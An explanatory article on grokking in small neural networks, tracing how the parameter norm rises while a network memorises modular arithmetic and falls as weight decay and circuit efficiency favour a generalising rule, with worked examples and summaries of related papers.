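# How Parameter Norms Change as Neural Networks Move from Memorising to Generalising

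## The parameter norm and its rise and fall in a network that first memorises

The parameter norm of a neural network is a single number that measures the overall size of the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. The network takes an input as a list of numbers, multiplies and adds these with its weights through one or more layers, and produces a score for each possible answer. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the right answers get higher scores. In some networks, the parameter norm rises while the network memorises its training examples, then falls as the network learns to answer new examples correctly, sometimes many thousands of steps later. Researchers have studied this mostly in tiny networks that do arithmetic, because they can work out what these networks compute once trained.

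### Fitting the data and shrinking the weights

The error that training reduces is called the loss, and for tasks with a fixed list of possible answers it is usually cross-entropy. Softmax turns the network's scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability. A network that guesses evenly among 113 answers has a loss of ln 113, about 4.7, while one that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01. The margin is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score. With two possible answers, a margin of 2 gives a loss of about 0.13, and a margin of 4 gives about 0.018. No finite margin brings the loss to zero, so a network that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by scaling up all its scores,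 which widens the margins.

At each step, the training procedure computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate η scales this move. One pass through the training data is an epoch. Researchers hold back some examples as test data. A network that does well on the training data but badly on the test data has memorised.

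Most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have far more weights than training examples. The weight settings that fit the training data perfectly make up the zero-loss set, and in an overparameterised network they form a continuum. (With cross-entropy, "zero" has to mean "negligibly small".) *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives about the smallest possible example, a model with two weights, ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and one training example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit it, so the zero-loss set is a straight line. The points (1, 1) and (3, −1) both lie on that line, but (1, 1) adds any two numbers correctly, while (3, −1) gives 3 for 2 + 3.

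These two settings fit the training data equally well but differ in size. The parameter norm measures that size as the square root of the sum of the squared weights, ‖θ‖ = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + …), where θ stands for all the weights together. It is about 1.41 at (1, 1), the smallest value on the line, and 3.16 at (3, −1). Many papers plot the squared norm ‖θ‖² instead. It rises and falls at the same times as the norm but changes by a larger factor. When the norm halves, the squared norm drops to a quarter.

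Weight decay is a rule that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. With strength λ, the plain version of the step is

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. In the two-weight model the loss quickly falls to almost nothing, and from then on the shrinking of the norm accounts for all the learning that remains, as the weights slide along the line towards (1, 1). The example is convenient in one respect: the fit with the smallest norm happens to be the correct rule for addition. Nothing guarantees that in general.

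Adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss also pulls weights towards zero. The penalty's gradient is λθ, so in an ordinary gradient step it subtracts ηλθ, the same amount as weight decay. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the two methods are not equivalent under Adam, a widely used training method that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so a weight whose gradients are typically a hundred times larger than another's is pulled towards zero roughly a hundred times more weakly. Their remedy, AdamW, divides only the gradient of the loss and shrinks all weights by the same fraction. Every run with weight decay described below used AdamW.

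### A puzzle with blanks, and a run that went on too long

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. Modulo 12, 9 + 5 is 2. Modulo 5 the whole table has 25 entries, and here seven of them are missing:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | ? | 4 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| **4** | 4 | ? | 1 | 2 | ? |

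The filled cells are the training data and the blanks are the test data. A person can fill in the blanks at once because they know, for example, that 3 comes after 2. The network starts without this information, because it receives each number as a symbol with no order or size. Its weights may come to store the eighteen filled cells as separate facts, which is a memorising solution and gets the blanks right only by chance. The weights may instead come to compute the sum, which is a generalising solution.

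*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on puzzles of this kind. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the OpenAI team found their main result by accident when they let a small network train far longer than usual. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97, the network trained on half of the table. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and did not catch up until close to step 1,000,000. The loss on the unseen half rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. The network had around 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols, and fewer than 5,000 training equations.

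Power and colleagues named this late generalisation grokking. The long delay appeared when the training set was close to the minimum the network needed to generalise in the time allowed. With more data, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised the training set but never generalised, even when trained on 95% of the table.

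Power and colleagues also tried a range of changes to the training method. Weight decay helped most, more than halving the data the network needed compared with most of the alternatives. A variant of weight decay that pulled the weights back towards their random starting values also helped, but less. They concluded that a tendency towards small weights explains part of the benefit but not all of it. The million-step run had no weight decay, so grokking can happen without it.

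### One run from start to finish

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses the most important run for understanding the norm. The task was addition modulo 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained a network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network was a single-layer transformer that read two numbers and an equals sign and turned each symbol into a list of 128 numbers (its embedding). It combined these lists in an attention stage with four parallel heads, then in a layer of 512 neurons, and produced 113 scores, one per possible answer. It had somewhat over 220,000 weights, nearly sixty for every training pair. Training used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, for 40,000 epochs. Each step used all the training pairs, so one epoch was one step.

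The network generalised after about 10,000 epochs, and Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule it had learned. The rule places the numbers 0 to 112 evenly around a circle, with each number a at the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers wind around the circle. Adding a and b then means rotating by the angle for a and then by the angle for b, and sums wrap around at 113 because whole turns lead back to the start. The embedding holds the sine and cosine of each number's angle. The middle of the network combines these using the trigonometric identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and the last stage gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

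One frequency is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves separates it from the right answer. This network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of those five cosine waves accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real scores with that sum, test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, which is good evidence that the five waves produce the network's correct answers and the remainder is noise.

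Knowing the rule, they could go back through the run and use two measures to track how much of it was present at each point. *Restricted loss* is the loss after deleting everything from the scores except the five frequencies and a constant. It is low once the rule works by itself. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the five frequencies. Memorised answers follow no regular wave, so they should be spread thinly over all frequencies, and deleting five of them should leave the answers mostly intact. Excluded loss therefore stays low as long as the network fits the training pairs by memorising them.

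Memorisation lasted until about epoch 1,400. Training loss fell to near zero while test loss stayed high. Restricted loss also stayed high, and excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was fitting the training data without using the five frequencies.

For the next 8,000 epochs, training loss stayed flat and low while test loss stayed flat and high. Nanda and colleagues call this phase circuit formation, where a circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. Excluded loss rose, which means the fit to the training pairs increasingly depended on the five frequencies. Restricted loss began to fall, and the sum of squared weights, ‖θ‖², fell smoothly throughout. In this run each step of weight decay shrinks every weight by a thousandth, so a weight that the loss gradient did not affect would halve in about 700 steps. By epoch 9,400 it would be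 less than a thousandth of its size at the start of the phase. The gradient must have steadily rebuilt any weight that was still sizeable by then.

Generalisation became visible in the test metrics during cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to about 14,000, when test loss dropped suddenly and test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Restricted loss kept falling, while excluded loss levelled off. Training loss stayed low and settled slightly below its earlier level, and ‖θ‖² dropped sharply.

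So the norm had been falling for some 8,000 epochs before test accuracy jumped, and the rule had been forming over the same period. Test accuracy lagged because the network's scores on an unseen pair are the sum of what the rule contributes and what the memorised material contributes. The memorised contribution is arbitrary on unseen pairs, and while it is large it outweighs the rule's. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies in the scores partway through training, the network did better on unseen pairs than it did with its full scores.

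They take the fall in ‖θ‖² during circuit formation as a sign that weight decay drives that phase. Timing alone would be weak evidence, but they also varied the strength of the decay. Without weight decay or any other restraint on the weights, the network memorised but did not generalise. Excluded loss never rose, so the rule had not begun to form. Compared with the standard run, the network generalised later with λ = 0.3 and sooner with λ = 3. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, could replace weight decay at moderate settings. The result without decay seems to conflict with the million-step run of Power and colleagues, though this network trained for only 40,000 epochs.

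Four more runs from different random starting weights also finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but went through the later phases at different times. The delay between memorising and generalising also depended strongly on the amount of training data. There was no delay with 60% or more of the pairs, while with 10% or 20% the network had not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

### The same curve on other tasks

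Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, repeated the exercise for other groups. A group is a set of things that combine in pairs under certain rules. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Their main network learned this rearrangement group from 40% of its table. It was simpler than the transformer above, with one hidden layer and no attention.

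Their account also shows most clearly how the norm rises before it falls. The sum of squared weights peaked at the end of memorisation, around epoch 2,000. It declined during circuit formation, between about epochs 2,200 and 87,000, and dropped sharply during cleanup, between epochs 87,000 and 120,000. Circuit formation lasted roughly ten times as long as in the addition run, although the learning rate and weight decay were the same. The rate at which decay shrinks the weights therefore cannot be the only thing that determines the timing.

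Chughtai and colleagues then checked seven groups on two kinds of network, with four random starts each, and found the same general method in every case. The network represents each element as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. For modular addition these are rotation matrices, and the method reduces to the Fourier rule. This gives some support for a general norm curve, but less than seven groups might suggest, because the squared-norm curve they describe phase by phase comes from the single run on rearrangements, the training recipe was nearly the same as in the earlier paper, and two of the three researchers had also worked on that paper.

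In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat grokking as the best-controlled case of a mechanism developing gradually while the network's behaviour changes all at once. They caution that nearly all the evidence that internal changes precede changes in behaviour is retrospective, because researchers get measures such as restricted loss by dissecting the finished network and then apply them to copies saved earlier in training. Grokking also turns up almost exclusively in closed tasks like these, and nobody has shown that the numbers carry over to the training of large language models.

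The parameter norm avoids the first of these problems. Much of its appeal is that anyone can compute it at any step, in any network, without knowing what rule the network will eventually learn. But it combines the memorised answers, the partly learned rule and whatever is left of the random starting weights into one total, so a fall in the norm does not show which of them shrank.

It also leaves open whether the norm drives the change, follows it, or merely accompanies it. The norm plainly drives the change in the two-weight model of *The Geometry of Grokking*, where the weights can only shrink once the model fits the data. *Omnigrok* (2022) makes a related case for larger networks, attributing the delay to a region of large norm in which weights can fit the training data and still fail on the test data. But the sharp drop in norm during cleanup looks at least as much like a consequence of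 the change. Once the network can fit the training data using the rule, the gradient does little to maintain what it memorised, so weight decay gradually removes it, especially if the rule can produce the same scores with a smaller norm. And since the million-step run of 2022 generalised without weight decay, a falling norm may merely accompany generalisation in networks that happen to have a force shrinking their weights.

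## Why the norm rises while the training data are being fitted

In the network that Chughtai and colleagues trained on permutations, the sum of squared weights rose until memorisation ended, around epoch 2,000. The loss itself can cause such a rise, even in a model with a single weight.

### One weight and one example

Take a model that chooses between two answers and has one weight, w, and one training example. A positive w gives the right answer and a negative w the wrong one. Let the margin equal w, so that the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)). When the learning rate is very small, gradient descent becomes a smooth motion known as gradient flow, with time t equal to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Without weight decay, w moves at the speed

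dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w),

which is also the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. This probability never reaches zero, so w never stops growing. From a start at w = 0 it obeys w + e^w = t + 1, which soon brings it close to ln t. The weight is about 6.9 at t = 1,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000. The model has answered correctly since just after the start, so practically all of this growth comes after accuracy has reached 100%. Training a thousand times longer only doubles the weight, but it cuts the loss from about 0.001 to about 0.000001.

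If the weight w starts at −2, the model is wrong at first. The gradient still moves w upwards, so its size falls from 2 to 0 before it starts to rise.

Weight decay subtracts λw from the rate at which w grows, so growth stops when the push from the loss, 1/(1 + e^w), equals λw. This happens at about w = 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and about w = 7.2 for λ = 0.0001. Making the decay a hundred times weaker only about doubles the final weight, because the push from the loss shrinks exponentially as w grows.

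Squared-error loss behaves differently because it sets a target for the score. If the target is 1 and the loss is ½(w − 1)², the weight changes at a rate of 1 − w, so it approaches 1 and stays there even without weight decay. With weight decay of λ = 0.01, it settles at 0.99.

### The balance of forces in a network

The same reasoning applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c to the power k. A plain layered network is homogeneous if it has no added constants (biases) and its neurons pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Its k is the number of layers, so doubling every weight in a two-layer network quadruples its output.

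Suppose again that there are two possible answers. Let mᵢ be the margin on the i-th of n training examples, ℓ(mᵢ) the loss on it, and L the average loss. Under gradient flow with weight decay, the weights move at the velocity −∇L − λθ. Only the part of this motion that points along θ changes the norm, and taking the dot product with θ picks it out:

d/dt ½‖θ‖² = −θ·∇L − λ‖θ‖².

Homogeneity turns θ·∇L into something simpler. Scaling the weights by c scales each margin by c to the power k, and differentiating this relation at c = 1 gives θ·∇mᵢ = k mᵢ, a result due to Euler. The slope ℓ′(mᵢ) is negative, because a larger margin means a smaller loss. So

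d/dt ½‖θ‖² = (k/n) Σ |ℓ′(mᵢ)| mᵢ − λ‖θ‖².

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) derives the sum over examples for a closely related loss, e^(−m), without weight decay.

A correctly classified example has a positive margin and pushes the norm up. A misclassified example pulls it down. An example with a margin of zero can turn the weights but not lengthen them. Weight decay always pulls the norm down, in proportion to ‖θ‖² and regardless of the data. For cross-entropy with two answers, |ℓ′(m)| is 1/(1 + e^m), and the strength of each example's push, leaving out the factor k/n, is as follows:

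| Margin m | Push on the norm, m/(1 + e^m) |
|---|---|
| −2 | −1.76 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1.28 | 0.28 (the maximum) |
| 4 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.0005 |

An example misclassified by a margin of 2 cancels the largest possible push from six correctly classified examples. The norm may therefore stall or dip early in training, when many answers are still wrong. It climbs once most examples are classified correctly, and the push then fades as their margins widen. With more than two possible answers, each wrong answer contributes its probability times the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds its own, and the example's push is the sum of these contributions.

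The equation is only a guide to the runs described earlier, because Nanda and colleagues' transformer is not homogeneous and AdamW rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Finite steps also increase the norm slightly, an effect that gradient flow leaves out, since even a step at right angles to θ moves the weights further from zero.

The norm does not have to rise during fitting. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) analysed homogeneous networks that start with very large weights and a small weight decay λ. Large weights amplify small changes of direction, so such a network can fit its training data while the direction of its weights barely changes. They proved that the norm shrinks roughly as e^(−λt) during this period, as it would under weight decay alone. The norm therefore typically rises during memorisation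 in networks whose initial weights are small enough for the loss to increase it faster than weight decay reduces it.

For squared error with targets of 1 and −1, each example's push on the norm is proportional to m(1 − m), where m is the output times the target. The push is upward while the output lies between zero and its target, and downward if the output has the wrong sign or overshoots. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) calculates that weight decay makes the outputs of a homogeneous network stop short of their targets by the fraction kλ/(Λ + kλ). Here k is the network's degree of homogeneity, λ is the weight decay strength, and Λ is the rate at which the gradient corrects a given pattern of errors. With k = 2, λ = 0.01 and Λ = 1, the shortfall is about 2%.

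### Why perfect accuracy does not end the growth

Varma, Shah and colleagues proved in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) that once every training answer is right, scaling up the scores always lowers the cross-entropy. The loss on one example is ln(1 + Σ e^(wrong score − right score)), summed over the wrong answers. When the answer is right, every exponent is negative, and scaling up the scores makes it more negative. The proof does not depend on how the network arrives at its scores, so it holds for both memorising and generalising solutions.

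Varma and colleagues describe the cross-entropy gradient and weight decay as opposing forces that must balance wherever training converges. In one randomly chosen run of theirs on modular addition, training accuracy was already perfect by step 200, when the norm was at its maximum. Test loss had risen by then, as expected if the network was memorising.

Over the next 1,300 steps the norm fell, but training loss kept dropping quickly. Varma and colleagues split the right answer's score into a part that follows the cosine waves of the generalising rule and a remainder, which they attribute to memorisation. They warn that this split tends to overstate the rule's share, but both parts grew during this stretch. The researchers suggest the norm fell because training was removing weights that contributed nothing useful. So confidence can grow while the norm falls, provided the weights change direction.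 The one-weight model cannot change direction, so its norm, which starts at zero, can only rise and level off.

### Where the weights point as they grow

Without decay, the growing weights do settle on a direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for linear models, in which the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. They assumed that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly, that the loss is smooth and falls towards zero exponentially (as cross-entropy does), and that the learning rate is constant and small enough. From any starting point, the weights then follow

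w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. For almost every dataset the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so the direction of w tends to that of ŵ. This is also the direction with the largest margin for a given norm.

The result follows from the exponential in the loss. An example with a margin of 5 affects the gradient about 2.7 times as much as one with a margin of 6. Once the weights have doubled, the margins are 10 and 12, and the first example has about 7.4 times the effect of the second. The examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient, which turns the weights to widen those margins. Training therefore has an implicit bias, meaning that it favours some perfect fits over others although nothing in the loss penalises large weights. This bias acts very slowly, with the error in the direction shrinking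 only like 1/ln t while the loss shrinks like 1/t.

The length of ŵ is 1 divided by the largest margin that weights of norm 1 can achieve. The norm therefore grows more slowly on data that allow a wide margin than on data that allow only a narrow one.

Lyu and Li extended the theory to homogeneous networks with an exponential-type loss, assuming that the training loss eventually falls low enough to guarantee that every training answer is right. The norm then grows like (ln t)^(1/k). Between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, it doubles in a linear model but grows by only about 40% in a two-layer network. A smoothed version of the normalised margin, which is the smallest margin divided by ‖θ‖ to the power k, never decreases. Any direction the weights settle on satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for the largest normalised margin. These conditions guarantee the largest margin in a linear model,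 but in a deep network the weights may settle on a direction whose normalised margin is far from the largest.

Lyu and Li also trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate, the normalised margin had reached about 0.00018 and was still rising slowly. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs.

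*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) brings the theory closer to the networks people use by extending it to ones that are only nearly homogeneous, including some with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The norm grows at the same rate as in homogeneous networks and the direction converges, but the training loss must first fall below a stricter threshold, which depends on how far the network departs from homogeneity.

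Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, showed that the training method determines which margin grows. Gradient descent favours a large margin relative to ‖θ‖, while Adam favours one relative to the largest single weight. Their proof requires a smooth homogeneous network, two classes and a shrinking learning rate, and it assumes that the direction of θ converges. They tested the result on two-layer networks that classified 2,048 MNIST digits as odd or even, and each method did best on the margin that the theory predicts it favours. Most of the grokking experiments use relatives of Adam, which do not inherently favour a small ‖θ‖, so any such preference has to come from something else, such as weight decay.

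These theorems describe the limit of infinitely long training without weight decay. Real runs never reach that limit, and finite numerical precision can interfere long before it. The theorems also concern margins on the training examples, and a large training margin does not guarantee correct answers on new examples.

### Rising norms with and without generalisation

Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network without weight decay on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of its last layer rose from 13.6 to 27.5. Meanwhile, the error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Scaling up the weights also makes the network more confident in its remaining mistakes, and cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. This may also explain part of the long rise in test loss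 in Power and colleagues' million-step run.

A growing norm can also make a model perform worse on new data. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies linear models with at least as many dimensions as training examples, where some of the labels are wrong by chance. As the norm grows without limit, so does the expected loss on new data, and the model's predicted probabilities stay wrong by a fixed amount. In a simulation with 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the error rate on new data also rose once the model fitted every training label.

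Stopping early avoids this and works much like weight decay. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of problems including this one, stopping early and penalising the squared norm give similar weights: the ratio of their norms is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. In the one-weight model, stopping at t = 100 leaves the weight at about 4.6, while a weight decay of 0.01 holds it at 3.4.

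The norm rises even when there is nothing to memorise. In *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) trained a single-layer model to reproduce the answers of a fixed "teacher" model, using new examples at every step. They treat the norm as an inverse temperature, where a larger norm concentrates the model's probabilities more sharply on one answer. The norm grew roughly as t^0.33 under stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples per step, and as t^0.44 under Adam, both far faster than ln t.

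The balance equation explains the exponent of about one third. In a fixed training set, every margin eventually becomes large and the push dies away, but new data always include some examples close to the boundary between two answers, so the push continues. The share of these examples shrinks in proportion to 1/‖θ‖, so ½‖θ‖² increases at a rate proportional to 1/‖θ‖, and the norm grows as the cube root of t.

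The norm ‖θ‖ can also keep rising while a network generalises on modular addition, one of the tasks where grokking first appeared. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) observed this in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* when they replaced weight decay with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values.

A rising norm is thus usually a sign that the network is growing more confident in the training answers, however it produces them. In the balance equation, the push from the loss depends only on k and the margins on the training examples, so a network that has stored the answers and one that computes them get the same push if they have the same k and training margins. They can still need different norms to produce those margins.

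## Why a shared rule can cost less norm than memorised answers

Each memorised answer adds to the parameter norm, while a shared rule adds to it only once, however many answers it covers. The size of this difference is easiest to see in a linear model, where there is a known formula for the smallest norm that fits the data.

### The cost of fitting random labels

Suppose each of n training examples has d features, drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a label of +1 or −1 chosen by coin toss. These are nuisance features, meaning they carry no information about the labels. When n is less than d, many settings of a linear model's weights reproduce every label exactly, and the smallest norm among them is the minimum needed to memorise the labels.

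Memorising a single label requires only a small norm. The smallest weights that fit it are proportional to the example's features, and their squared norm is 1 divided by the sum of the squared features, or about 1/d. Each further label adds more to the squared norm, because the change in the weights must not alter the earlier outputs. The change can therefore use only the part of the new example's features at right angles to all the earlier examples, and that part gets shorter as examples accumulate.

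Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the average cost while studying why prediction error peaks when a model has about as many features as examples. For labels that are pure noise with variance 1, the cheapest fit has an expected squared norm of

c = n/(d − n − 1),

and coin-toss labels give the same result. With d = 1,000, c is 0.11 for 100 examples, 1.0 for 500 and 9.1 for 900. The cost per example rises about ninefold between 100 and 900 examples.

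### Adding a feature that carries the label

Now add one more feature, equal to s times the label in every example, old or new. A weight of 1/s on this shared feature fits any number of examples for a squared norm of 1/s². The cheapest fit, however, uses both kinds of feature. If the shared feature has weight a, it supplies a fraction as of each label, and the nuisance features supply the remaining 1 − as. Scaling an output by some factor scales the squared norm behind it by the square of that factor, so the total squared norm is

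a² + (1 − as)²c.

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the shared feature's share of the output,

as = s²c/(1 + s²c),

and a total squared norm of c/(1 + s²c). This is always below c, the cost of memorising alone, and below 1/s², the cost of the rule alone. For s = 1 and d = 1,000:

| Training examples | Squared norm, memorising only | Squared norm, cheapest fit | Share of the shared feature | Accuracy on new examples |
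|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 10% | 63% |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 50% | 84% |
| 900 | 9.1 | 0.90 | 90% | 99.9% |

This share determines the accuracy. On a new example, the shared feature pushes the output towards the right label, while the weights on the nuisance features add random noise whose typical size is the norm of those weights. Going from 100 to 900 training examples raises the push from 0.10 to 0.90, while the typical noise stays at 0.30.

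All three fits reproduce their training labels perfectly. The one that generalises best has the largest norm, which is low only compared with the norm needed to memorise the same 900 labels. A low norm therefore means little unless we know how much data the model has fitted.

Memorising alone and the rule alone require the same norm when n = (d − 1)/(1 + s²). That is about 800 examples for s = 0.5, 500 for s = 1 and 200 for s = 2. A weak shared feature needs a large weight, so memorising requires less norm than the rule up to a larger number of examples.

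Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, produced delayed generalisation, or grokking, in a linear model of this kind with one useful feature, three spurious ones and two training examples. They started it with weights of 0.9 on the spurious features and 0.0005 on the useful one. Test accuracy trailed training accuracy until about epoch 2,000. Without weight decay, they saw no grokking. They needed the unequal starting weights to get a clear delay, so the experiment doesn't show that linear models usually grok.

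### Circuit efficiency

In a network nobody supplies the shared feature. Training has to build it, and this takes time. The theory that Varma and colleagues put forward in 2023 combines that delay with the difference in cost. They call a circuit more efficient if it produces the same scores with a smaller parameter norm, and they explain grokking with three ingredients:

- The network can fit the training data with a generalising circuit or a memorising one.
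- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- Training builds the generalising circuit more slowly.

The network therefore memorises first. Once the generalising circuit exists, strengthening it and weakening the memorising one can keep training scores high with a smaller norm. This shift also improves test performance. In the run whose norm peaked at step 200, the rule was contributing more than memorisation to the right answer's score by step 1,500. Test loss began to fall at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000.

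In their debate *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, the researchers Kaarel and Dmitry explain the rule's efficiency in much the same way as in the linear example. A generalising circuit reuses the same weights to raise the right score on many examples, while memorising uses separate weights for each example. They suggest that memorising is faster because storing one answer takes roughly one effective weight, which training can find easily, whereas a rule needs many weights to fit together before it helps much. Varma and colleagues leave open why generalising circuits are slow to learn.

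To check that the three ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues built a simulation that uses two fixed lookup tables, rather than a network, to represent the circuits. Both tables give the right answers on the training data. On the test data, the generalising table is still right, but the memorising table gives wrong answers with high confidence. Each table's scores are multiplied by a strength, and gradient descent trains only these strengths. At strength 1, the generalising table has a norm of 1 and the memorising table has a norm of 2. Each strength is the product of two numbers, and it grows slowly if one of them starts near zero. That number starts at 0.005 for the generalising table and at 1 for the memorising table.

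The simulation reproduced the familiar curves. Training loss fell early, and test loss stayed high until the generalising table began to grow noticeably at around step 2,500. That table then took over from the memorising table, and the total norm fell. Varma and colleagues ran two controls. When they raised the generalising table's norm to 4, it never grew and test loss stayed high. When they gave both tables the same starting numbers, test loss fell at the same time as training loss. The simulation assumes the difference in efficiency, so it doesn't show whether real networks have it.

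They also proved how the lowest-norm combination divides strength among circuits with identical scores on the training data. Suppose a circuit with norm P at strength 1 has norm w^(1/k)P at strength w, as it would in a homogeneous network of degree k. If k is 2 or more, the circuit with the smallest P gets all the strength, but if k is below 2, every circuit gets some, in proportion to P^(−2k/(2−k)). The linear example is the case k = 1, where strength is proportional to 1/P². The squared norms there are 1/s² for the rule and c for memorising, so the rule is s²c times as strong as memorising, which gives the shares in the table above. The simulation used k = 1.2, and in its lowest-norm combination the generalising table is eight times as strong as the memorising one.

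### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues argue for the difference in efficiency by considering what happens when one training example is added. On average, the extra example cannot make a network more efficient, because training on the smaller dataset would already have favoured any circuit that fitted the larger one equally well with less norm. A memorising circuit has to change to fit the new example and usually needs more norm, while a generalising circuit already answers it correctly and can stay as it is.

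Memorising a handful of examples should take less parameter norm than fitting them with a rule. As the dataset grows, memorising takes more norm while the rule takes the same amount, and the two are equal at the critical dataset size. Well above this size, Varma and colleagues expect grokking, provided training finds the rule more slowly than it memorises. They expect a network trained on far fewer examples than this to go on memorising. If a task has few possible inputs, even a dataset containing all of them may be smaller than the critical size.

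The strength of weight decay should not move this point, because it multiplies the norm penalty on both circuits by the same factor. It can still affect how long the change takes.

Varma and colleagues measured how much norm memorising and the shared rule each need on addition modulo 113, using a one-layer transformer like that of Nanda and colleagues. They trained networks on randomly assigned answers so that the networks could only memorise. For networks that only use the rule, they trained on large datasets and kept the runs in which more than 95% of the size of the scores came from the cosine waves of the generalising rule. They varied the weight decay to obtain a range of norms. The random-label networks needed a larger norm to reach a given score as the dataset grew, while the rule-only networks needed the same norm at every dataset size.

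These are trends across many runs, and the random starting weights made a large difference. Memorising networks had a much wider range of norms than rule-only networks, and some were more efficient than the rule. Rule-only networks varied so much between starts that the link between norm and score was visible only when comparing runs with the same starting weights. Varma and colleagues suspect that different starts lead to rules with different frequencies, some more efficient than others. If so, the critical dataset size would also vary from run to run.

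### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If the account is right, a network should be able to lose a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums until they answered every one correctly, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%, which they call ungrokking. Test accuracy fell sharply over a narrow range of subset sizes, and the final accuracy was almost the same at every strength of weight decay they tried.

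Ungrokking is the best evidence for the efficiency account. Slow learning cannot explain it, because the networks had already learned the rule. New data that contradict the old cannot explain it either, because the subset contained only sums the networks had already learned. Ungrokking also appeared on nine other tasks, and for most of them the transition came at the same subset size regardless of weight decay.

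Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network could end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six finished with middling test accuracy long after fitting the training data, including one that settled at 83%. The researchers call this semi-grokking. Many others paused at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. In one hand-picked run with 1,532 sums, test accuracy reached about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Then the norm dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%.

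Semi-grokking is weaker evidence than ungrokking because the theory allowed it without requiring it. Under the theorem on combinations, mixtures can last only if k is below 2, but a plain network with two or more layers has a k of at least 2. If transformers scale roughly the same way, the mixtures should be temporary, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully with more training.

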